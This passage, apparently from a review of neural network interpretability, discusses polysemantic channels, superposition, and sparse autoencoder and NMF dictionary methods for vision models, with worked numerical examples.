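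The residual stream is less uniform in practice than the theory suggests. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in language models the stream has no preferred axes before training, but training makes a few coordinates behave differently from the rest. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that removing such coordinates can noticeably harm a model. But the existence of a few abnormal coordinates doesn't suggest that an ordinary coordinate stands for a concept.

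This affects how to compare neurons with dictionary features in a transformer. There is little reason to expect the coordinates of the residual stream to be interpretable, so outperforming them is weak evidence in favor of a dictionary. The hidden neurons of the MLP blocks are a fairer comparison.

### Concepts spread over several channels

A channel can be more readable than a random direction and still capture only part of a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much a single channel misses. For each of 682 Broden concepts, they found the AlexNet channel whose mask matched it best. They then learned a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer to mark the concept's pixels as accurately as possible.

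The combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. A combination can always copy the best channel by giving the others no weight, so it should rarely do worse. The exceptions were mostly very small objects and concepts with so few examples that the learned weights overfitted the training images. The size of the improvement is more informative than these percentages, and for some colours the combination scored up to four times as high as the best channel.

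Most concepts didn't require all of the layer's channels. In the fifth layer, which has 256 channels, accuracy at marking a concept's pixels peaked with the top 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The channels that did well alone also tended to get the largest weights in the combination. So a readable channel is a useful guide to where the network represents a concept, even if it is only part of the representation.

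Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share channels. About 15% of first-layer channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable, because there were almost 11 concepts per channel in that layer. Sharing can also reflect a broader concept that Broden has no label for. One fifth-layer channel matched sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

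These results show that information about a concept is spread across channels. But Fong and Vedaldi chose the weights to match human labels, so the network may not use the same combinations.

### Removing one channel at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the channels that look most meaningful also matter most to the network. They measured how strongly each channel favours one class with

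selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the channel's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0. The researchers then set each channel to zero and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

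That warning doesn't easily apply to channels like the curve detectors. Curves appear in images of many classes, so a perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features.

A second problem is that averaging over all classes hides damage to a few, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

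With 365 classes, the worst-affected class will often show a sizeable drop in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions from the same layer as a control. The largest drops this caused were smaller than those from removing channels, so the channels were more specialised than random directions. Removing more selective channels also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. The two studies are compatible, since a channel can matter a great deal for recognising bedrooms and hardly affect average accuracy.

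### The case for channels

The strongest argument for channels is that they are part of the network, which computes a value for each one. Researchers may label a channel wrongly, but the channel itself is not an artefact of their method, because they all get the same channels. With a dictionary feature, they also have to check whether the network uses it or whether it only helps to rebuild the network's activations.

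Channels need no second model, and they preserve the whole activation vector. The 256 directions of a random rotation also preserve it, but channels differ from them because the non-linearity acts on each channel separately. This difference comes from how the network computes, so it holds whether or not people can interpret the channels.

The network's design fixes the channel directions, but whether the channels are readable depends on training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues for studying single units but acknowledges that this approach relies on readable units emerging during training. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, its value and weights are still exact, but they describe a mixture of the two.

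## Why one channel responds to several unrelated things

Channel 4e:55, in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues use it as their example of a polysemantic channel, which is one that responds to several unrelated things. A channel that responds to only one thing is monosemantic.

Channel 4e:55 probably responds to cats and cars separately, rather than to some subtle property they share. Feature visualization for the channel produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny front of a car, each recognisable on its own. If the channel detected a shared property, the synthetic images would probably show that property instead.

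Later networks have similar channels. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that Dreyer and colleagues found in a ResNet50 in 2024. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

Such channels make circuits hard to read. If a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, the weights between them cover 25 pairs of meanings that nobody can consider separately. A strong positive weight from 4e:55 to a vehicle channel would make sense for cars, but cat faces would excite the vehicle channel too.

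### From one car detector to many dog detectors

InceptionV1's car circuit shows how a mixture can arise. One channel in mixed4c, an earlier layer than mixed4e, detects cars. It combines features from previous layers, responding to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Up to this layer, the circuit is as easy to understand as the one for curves.

Olah and colleagues found that, in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping a clean car detector.

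The network separates cars from dogs one layer before it mixes them, so Olah and colleagues think the mixing serves a purpose and doesn't just reflect a hard problem. The network has to tell apart around a hundred kinds of dog, and they guess that it puts cars into channels it already uses for dogs to free other channels for more important work. As long as dogs and cars don't appear together, later layers can still recover the dog signal accurately. The researchers called this arrangement superposition. The weights show where the car signal goes but not why, and one circuit can't show how common the pattern is.

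### Channels that only look mixed

A channel can respond to very different images and still detect one thing. For example, the dog-head channels respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call any channel that responds to several different cases "multifaceted" and reserve "polysemantic" for channels whose cases are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of multifaceted neurons to 2016 work by Nguyen and co-workers, which included a polysemantic neuron in its supplementary material.

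A channel can also look mixed because the observer hasn't recognised what it detects. High-low frequency detectors confused Olah and colleagues at first, because the photographs that activate them seem unrelated until someone notices the change of texture. Some channels that researchers call polysemantic may have a single description that nobody has thought of yet.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a language model neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to a single word with several senses. In a vision network, a shared colour or texture could similarly make a channel seem to respond to several unrelated things.

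The weights out of a channel are probably a better guide than the weights into it to whether the things it responds to are related. The incoming weights don't settle the question, because a dog-head channel and a cat-and-car channel both combine separate inputs. If later channels use left-facing and right-facing heads alike as evidence for a dog, the two are related. If later channels respond to cars and need other inputs to cancel the effect of cats, the channel combines unrelated things. Channels that respond to curves at two different angles are harder to classify, since both cases are curves.

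Researchers can avoid these doubts by using synthetic data. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that if the input features are independent random numbers, a neuron that combines several of them is clearly polysemantic. This is one reason much of the theory comes from small artificial networks.

### Superposition in numbers

The superposition hypothesis starts from the idea that a layer's activation vector *h* is a sum of feature directions:

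*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present and *d*ᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The layer has *m* channels, and the hypothesis is that *n* is larger than *m*.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt and colleagues tested the adding-up part of the formula on a vision transformer. They added the activation vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball, and found that the sum was similar to the vector for an image of both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result. Over ten examples, the similarity was well above a baseline, but it wasn't when they added raw pixels instead. This supports the formula, at least for the whole objects they tried, but it doesn't show that there are more features than channels.

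Only *m* directions can all be perpendicular to one another in a layer with *m* channels. If *n* is larger, some must overlap. To see what this costs, suppose a later layer tries to read feature *j* by taking the dot product of *h* with *d*ⱼ. The result is

*h* · *d*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. If two directions have a dot product of 0.1 and one feature is present at strength 1, the other appears to be present at strength 0.1 even when it is absent.

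Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the minimum overlap between *n* features in *m* channels. The squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, total at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For 1,000 features in 500 channels, this minimum is 1,000, spread over 999,000 ordered pairs, so a typical dot product can be as small as about 0.03. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of channels, so a wide layer can hold a great many features if the network can tolerate a little interference from each.

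A much smaller example shows how this affects individual channels. Suppose a layer has two channels and three features. Feature A, a cat face, has direction (1, 0). Feature B, a dog head, has direction (0, 1), and feature C, a car front, has direction (0.6, 0.8). The table gives each channel's value when only one feature is present, at strength 1.

| | Cat face (A) | Dog head (B) | Car front (C) | What excites the channel |
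|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Cat faces and car fronts |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Dog heads and car fronts |

Both channels are polysemantic, although each feature has its own direction. No channel responds only to cars, much as in InceptionV1 after mixed4c.

A value of 0.6 in channel 1 could come from a car front at full strength, a cat face at 0.6, or a cat face at 0.3 together with a car front at 0.5. A value of 0.8 in channel 2 could come from a car front at full strength or a dog head at 0.8. Higher values are ambiguous too, since channel 1 reaches 1 with either a full-strength cat face alone or a cat face at 0.4 together with a full-strength car front. If channel 1 is zero, there is no cat face or car front, but there may be a dog head. No value of either channel identifies the feature that is present, so dictionary methods use all the channel values together.

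The dot product of two features measures how much they interfere. Cats and dogs have a dot product of 0, so they don't interfere. Cars have a dot product of 0.6 with cats and 0.8 with dogs, so a later layer that reads along B gets the same value from a car at full strength as from a dog at 80% strength.

### Why rare features can share

An overlap of 0.8 is harmful only on images that contain at least one of the two features, and only when it matters which one is present. Shi and colleagues give an example that shows how much it helps when features are rare. Two features, each absent (0) or present (1), share a single number, which is the first feature minus the second. The number is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. If both are present, they cancel out, and the network treats the resulting zero as if neither were present.

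If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, sharing gives the wrong answer for both features with probability *p*². The total expected error is then 2*p*². If the network stored only the first feature and always treated the second as absent, the expected error would be *p*. With *p* = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing is worse when *p* is above 0.5.

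This works only because a non-linear step such as the ReLU separates positive from negative numbers. A linear readout can explain at most half of each feature's variance here, however rare the features are.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. The researchers trained a small network to squeeze a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each also had an importance *I*ⱼ, which set how heavily errors on that feature counted. The network rebuilt feature *j* as

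*f*′ⱼ = ReLU(*h* · *d*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ),

and training minimised the sum of *I*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − *f*′ⱼ)², adjusting the directions *d*ⱼ and the biases *b*ⱼ. The directions could have any length here, and a length near zero meant that the network had dropped the feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

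The researchers explain this as a balance between two effects. Storing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but overlap raises the error on others. When only feature *i* is present, at strength 1, its interference with feature *j* adds *I*ⱼ · ReLU(*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)² to the loss. A negative dot product adds no loss if the bias is zero or negative, because the ReLU outputs zero, so pairs of features with opposite directions appear first. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it lowers the reconstructed strength of features that are present.

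As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did. The researchers then gave the network one dimension for two features and varied both sparsity and the importance of the second feature, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The network either did not represent the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented both features in it, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

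It is reasonable to assume that features are sparse in images, since most positions in a photograph contain no curve or dog head. The toy network is less like a vision network in other ways. It only has to rebuild a list of features that the researchers wrote themselves, whereas InceptionV1 learns to classify photographs. It also gives each feature a single direction, which may suit a dog head better than a continuous family such as curves at every angle. The researchers say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

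### Two kinds of distributed code

People often call a representation "distributed" if it spreads an object over several channels, but such a representation doesn't have to involve superposition. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes superposition from composition using Thorpe's (1989) example of coloured shapes.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A local code has 16 channels, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle activates the "red" and "circle" channels. The code with the most superposition needs only four channels, because four on-or-off channels have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape.

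The compositional code represents a red circle with two channels, both monosemantic. In the four-channel code, each channel is on for eight of the coloured shapes, which may have nothing in common. A later layer can respond to anything red with one positive weight in the compositional code, but in the four-channel code, for most colours, no weighted sum of the channels picks out that colour.

The two strategies compete for the same patterns of channel activity. If ten features can appear in any combination, the layer needs a separate pattern for each of the 1,024 combinations, which takes ten on-off channels. Superposition can store many more features in ten channels, but only if most combinations never occur. Real images probably fall in between, since they contain several features at once but only a few of the possible ones. Olah describes a mixed code in which one pair of channels together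 means "green" and another pair means "square". Each channel is polysemantic, but the directions defined by the pairs have clear meanings and still combine freely.

### Other ways a channel can become mixed

A layer can have many polysemantic channels without using superposition. In the simplest case, each feature has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, but these directions don't line up with the channels. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that start out on two separate channels. After a 45-degree rotation, both channels respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by how well a readout can recover the features, not by the responses of single channels.

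*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes the odd mixtures in ResNet50 to this freedom to choose coordinates. This is probably only part of the explanation for convolutional channels, because the ReLU encourages features to align with channels during training. The explanation fits a transformer's residual stream better.

Mixing can also happen by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* argues that a network's random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows, in theory and in experiments, that it can occur even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. It can be caused by regularization, which penalises some solutions during training, or by noise in the neurons.

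Two unrelated features can land on the same channel by chance, and this is not rare when there are many features. Suppose a layer has 256 features and 4,096 channels, and each feature starts out best matched to a channel picked at random. There are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing a channel, so on average about eight pairs will share one, even though there are 16 channels for every feature. Whether a pair stays together during training probably depends on how often the two features appear in the same image. If they never do, the overlap may barely hurt the network's performance, so training may not separate them.

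*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds the possibility that noise during training encourages redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons, so a network loses less if it stores a feature in several places. The extra copies can end up in neurons that already have another role.

Superposition explains the car circuit more easily than an accidental collision does, because the network spreads cars over several dog channels instead of putting them into one. Redundancy would also spread a feature over several channels, so the circuit doesn't rule it out. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Their relative contributions matter in practice because adding channels should reduce accidental collisions but may not end superposition if there are always more useful features to store.

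### Mixed channels that look pure

A channel's top-activating images can hide the fact that it also responds to something else. In the two-channel example, channel 1 can reach 1 on cat faces but never exceeds 0.6 on cars alone. The nine strongest images in a large collection will probably all contain cats, so a researcher who looks only at those will label the channel "cat face".

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in a language model. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons and asked two annotators whether the sentences shared a pattern. Both annotators saw one for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% when the sentences were picked at random. But the pattern depended on which collection of text the sentences came from. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meanings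 of songs in one collection and statements about historical events in another. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Random directions did as well as neurons in this test, at 82%. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, as vision networks do with similar images. The result for random directions may not apply to channels, because the neurons tested were coordinates of BERT's final layer output, which have no non-linearity of their own. Channels also clearly beat random directions in Bau and colleagues' rotation test. The warning about top examples applies to both language and vision networks.

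Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network we miss if we look only at the images that excite it most. They set each channel of a ResNet50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on every image in ImageNet's validation set. They then added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the images that excited the channel most.

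| Images included, from the strongest down | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images are only 0.03% of the set, so each has more effect than the average image, but together they still account for very little of what the channel does. This measure may overstate the importance of weak activations because it counts every change as positive, so many tiny changes with no clear meaning can add up to a large share. Even so, a label based on 15 images leaves nearly all of the channel's effect unexamined.

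A channel's top images can miss a different concept that it responds to at lower activations. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Channel 140 responds to birds at every level of activation, though the kind of bird changes with the level. A researcher who saw only the top images would probably consider both channels monosemantic. The findings on curve detectors are less open to this error because the researchers sorted photographs from the whole range of activation.

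Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, with the weights fitted to all of the channel's activations. For channel 136, this description can include both snow and dogs. Anyone can test it by using it to predict the channel's value on new images.

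## How a sparse dictionary is learned from a vision network

Oikarinen and Weng keep the channel as the unit and give it a longer description, whereas dictionary methods replace the channel with features. These methods start from the superposition formula, *h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, and try to find both the direction *d* and the strength *f* of each feature from the activation vectors *h* alone. Many different answers would fit the same vectors, so every method needs an extra assumption to choose between them. The usual one is sparsity, which means that only a few features are present at any one position.

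To use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher chooses a layer, collects activation vectors from it, trains an encoder and a decoder on them, discards the features that never become active, and studies the rest.

### Collecting activation vectors

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained separate SAEs on the five early layers that the Circuits project had catalogued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of two vision transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

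InceptionV1 produces an activation vector at each of hundreds of positions in an image. Most of these vectors have small activations, for example over plain backgrounds, and many show little of interest, so much of the training would go to them if positions were sampled at random. Gorton instead sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, with a higher chance of picking positions that had larger activations. Dey and colleagues had sampled at random to represent the layer fairly. Gorton's sample deliberately overrepresents large activations, so a dictionary trained on it probably describes faint patterns less accurately.

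Stevens and colleagues picked patches at random, subtracted the average activation vector from each patch's vector and scaled the result to length 1. Without the scaling, patches with long vectors would produce larger errors and so have more influence on training.

Researchers training a dictionary on a vision transformer also have to choose between patch vectors and a single vector for the whole image. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their patch dictionaries with earlier whole-image ones, using a score for how similar the images that strongly activate a feature are to each other. The patch dictionaries scored between 0.0004 and 0.11, and the whole-image ones roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. Part of this gap may arise because the score compares entire images, and two photographs that share a branch in one corner can differ everywhere else.

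After its first three convolutional layers, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton first trained on one branch per layer, expecting each feature to stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. In an SAE trained on all the branches of mixed3b, however, many features seemed to be spread over several branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so training on a single branch suited them better than most features. Gorton regards the features from single branches as valid but warns that a dictionary trained this way misses others.

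### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes a code *z* with one entry per dictionary feature:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the code:

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*.

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is that feature's activation. Each row of *W*_enc holds the channel weights for detecting one feature. The encoder subtracts the offset vector *b*, and the decoder adds it back. The entries of *b*_enc act as thresholds, since a feature with a negative bias stays at zero until its score is high enough.

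Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the loss, averaged over the sampled vectors:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of *z*. The researcher sets λ to trade accuracy against sparsity. A count of the active features would measure sparsity more directly, and Stevens and colleagues use one to choose between trained SAEs. But the count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

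Training can reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction the same. Researchers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or, as Gorton did, by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Gorton used between two and eight times as many features as channels, and Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that a dictionary that is too small can mix features together. It analyses an SAE with one learned feature, on data with a general feature and a specific one that occurs only alongside it. The loss was lowest when the learned direction lay between the general feature and the sum of the two. Changing the sparsity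 penalty did not move this minimum, so the reconstruction term alone can cause the mixing.

### Decoding the two-channel example

The layer with two channels and three features shows what an encoder can do. The cat face has direction A = (1, 0), the dog head B = (0, 1) and the car front C = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions, its offset *b* is zero, and its encoder computes

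*z* = 5 × ReLU(*d* · *x* − 0.8)

for each direction *d*. This is the general formula with 5*d* as the row of *W*_enc and −4 as the bias. The table gives the code for four inputs, with every feature at strength 1.

| What is present | Activation vector | Cat face (A) | Dog head (B) | Car front (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog head | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
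| Cat face and dog head | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When a feature occurs alone, the encoder recovers it perfectly. Both channels respond to cars, but the cat and dog features do not. Researchers hope for this result when they train a dictionary on polysemantic channels.

When the cat and the dog appear together, the encoder gives the right values for both but also adds a car front at strength 3, although there is no car. The car front's score is (1, 1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.4, above the threshold of 0.8, because the cat and the dog each contribute to it. The decoder then outputs (2.8, 3.4) instead of (1, 1).

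A better choice of weights would not solve this. Before the ReLU, the car's score is a weighted sum of the channels plus a constant. The car's activation vector is also an average of three others, because

C = 0.2 A + 0.4 B + 0.4 (A + B),

and the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 1. Its score must therefore be the same average of the scores for the cat, the dog and the pair. If the car feature is to stay silent on all three, their scores must be zero or below, and then the score for a real car can't be positive either.

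Sparse coding, an older method, avoids this limit by searching for the best code for each input separately. An SAE replaces the search with one quick calculation, which is less accurate. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this simple form can't recover all the sparse codes that a search could.

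In a search, a feature that already explains the input suppresses similar ones. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compared a search with an ordinary feed-forward autoencoder on pictures of graphs. For one image patch, the search used 5 of its 128 dictionary elements, while all 128 of the autoencoder's filters responded.

A search would not rescue the two-channel example, however, because the L1 penalty favours the wrong answer. The true description of (1, 1) is A + B, with a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. But 1.25 C + 0.25 A also gives exactly (1, 1):

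1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (0.75 + 0.25, 1) = (1, 1).

The description with the lowest loss, only 1.5, contains a strong car front, a faint cat and no dog. Counting active features instead of adding up their activations would not help, since both descriptions use two.

### Features that occur together

The example shows that the encoder adds up evidence from features that are present together, and that the loss can be lower for a false combination of features than for the true one. Neither problem arises when features occur one at a time, so a dictionary is most reliable for features that rarely occur at the same position.

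Two channels are an extreme case, since features in a wide layer can overlap far less. If every pair of directions had a dot product of 0.1, more than eight other features would need to be present at full strength to push an absent feature's score above 0.8. But some features in real layers may overlap strongly, and related things such as wheels and car doors often appear in the same patch.

Co-occurrence also affects which directions an SAE learns. Suppose cat faces and dog heads always appeared together at equal strength. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between their directions would need an activation of 1.41 to rebuild both at strength 1, while two separate features would need activations totaling 2. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty may therefore lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features.

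*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested this argument. In its first two experiments, the data contained two pairs of features, and one feature from each pair was always present. Most of the trained SAEs learned the combinations. Commenters on the post objected that the data varied most along the combined directions, so the SAEs had no information that would single out the features the researchers had in mind. The lead researcher largely agreed. Activation vectors don't show that two things are separate if they always occur together, so these results point more to a limit on any method that uses only those vectors than to a defect in SAEs.

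*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which studies language models and toy data, found that an SAE mixes correlated features if it allows too few features to be active, and mixes features in other ways if it allows too many.

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether the fault lies in the encoder or the dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), searching for each code separately recovered the true features almost perfectly once the layer had enough channels for the number of features. The SAEs' codes reached a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the true features, regardless of the number of channels. The researchers then kept the SAEs' dictionaries but replaced their encoders with a search. The results still fell short of those from the original search, so the SAEs had also learned the wrong directions.

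### Variants and the problems they address

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and its direction is correct. The loss for an activation *z* is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trace many of the side effects of SAE training to this penalty.

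A TopK SAE needs no L1 penalty because its encoder keeps the *k* largest activations for each vector and sets the others to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the sparsity directly, but a patch of blank wall gets as many features as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors, which fixes only the average number per vector. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features.

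TopK does not solve the problem of co-occurring features. For the input (1, 1), the directions A, B and C have scores of 1, 1 and 1.4. With *k* = 2, an encoder that ranks features by these scores keeps the car, so it can't return both the cat and the dog.

Matryoshka SAEs address a problem called feature absorption. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by including the "bird" direction in its "sparrow" feature and leaving the "bird" feature inactive on sparrows. The "bird" feature then responds to all birds except sparrows, which is hard to guess from its top images. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups and has to reconstruct the activation vector from each group alone. The smallest group has too few features to cover every species, so training favours general features there. *CFM* (2026) uses six levels for a dictionary of 8,192 features, of which an average of 12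 are active per patch. The first level has about 65 features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared such levels with biological classification. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of species and chose the group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. They then measured how closely related the species were in the 16 images that most activated each feature. For features in later groups, these images tended to show more closely related species. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its Matryoshka SAE offered a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ReLU and TopK SAEs, although some of its features matched no simple concept in the vocabulary.

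Matching-pursuit SAEs, or MP-SAEs, change the encoder so that features no longer respond independently. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the direction with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Add that feature to the code, with the dot product as its activation, and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
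4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

For (1, 1), the first step selects the car at 1.4 and leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12). The second step selects the cat at 0.16 and leaves an error of 0.12. This is far more accurate than the simple encoder, whose reconstruction was off by 3, but the code still contains a car and no dog. The procedure is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier choice, a weakness that Costa and colleagues acknowledge.

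On artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a two-level tree, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed general concepts into specific ones. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and these relations, until related concepts overlapped too much. On four vision transformers, the MP-SAE also reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. Each extra step can only reduce its error, so a researcher can change the number of active features after training, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse if this number, *k*, changes.

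All of these variants treat each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that shuffling an image's patches would leave the training loss unchanged. Objects usually cover several neighbouring patches, but nothing in the loss favours a feature that covers a whole object over one with gaps in it. The paper's SPATIAL-SAE splits each code into a smooth part and a local part, and adds a penalty when the smooth parts of neighbouring patches differ. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data, but that data followed the same assumption of smooth and local parts, so the tests were likely to favour the method. On DINOv2, its features also matched concepts better, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately.

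### Non-negative matrix factorization and CRAFT

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) learns a dictionary without training an encoder. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use it in *CRAFT* to explain how an image classifier recognises a particular class. They collect all the images that the network assigns to the class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network's behaviour rather than the human labels. They cut random crops from these images, enlarge them to the normal input size, and run them through the network. For a convolutional network, they then average each channel over all positions to get one activation vector per crop.

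They stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix *H* and look for two smaller matrices that minimise

½‖*H* − *U W*ᵀ‖², with every entry of *U* and *W* zero or positive.

Each column of *W* is a direction, and each row of *U* gives how much of each direction is in one crop. For a new image, the researchers keep *W* fixed and search for the non-negative amounts that fit best. For the class "chain saw", the directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

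The entries of *U* and *W* cannot be negative, so directions can only add to one another. An unnecessary weight in one direction would add something that no other direction could remove, so both matrices tend to contain many zeros. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF to other factorization methods because it is fast and tends to give concepts that people find meaningful.

NMF also suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. An SAE can learn a direction such as (0.8, −0.6), which the layer could not produce for any image. Colin and colleagues chose CRAFT over SAEs for this reason and because SAE results depend more on the training settings. NMF can't be used on activations that include negative values, such as those in a transformer's residual stream.

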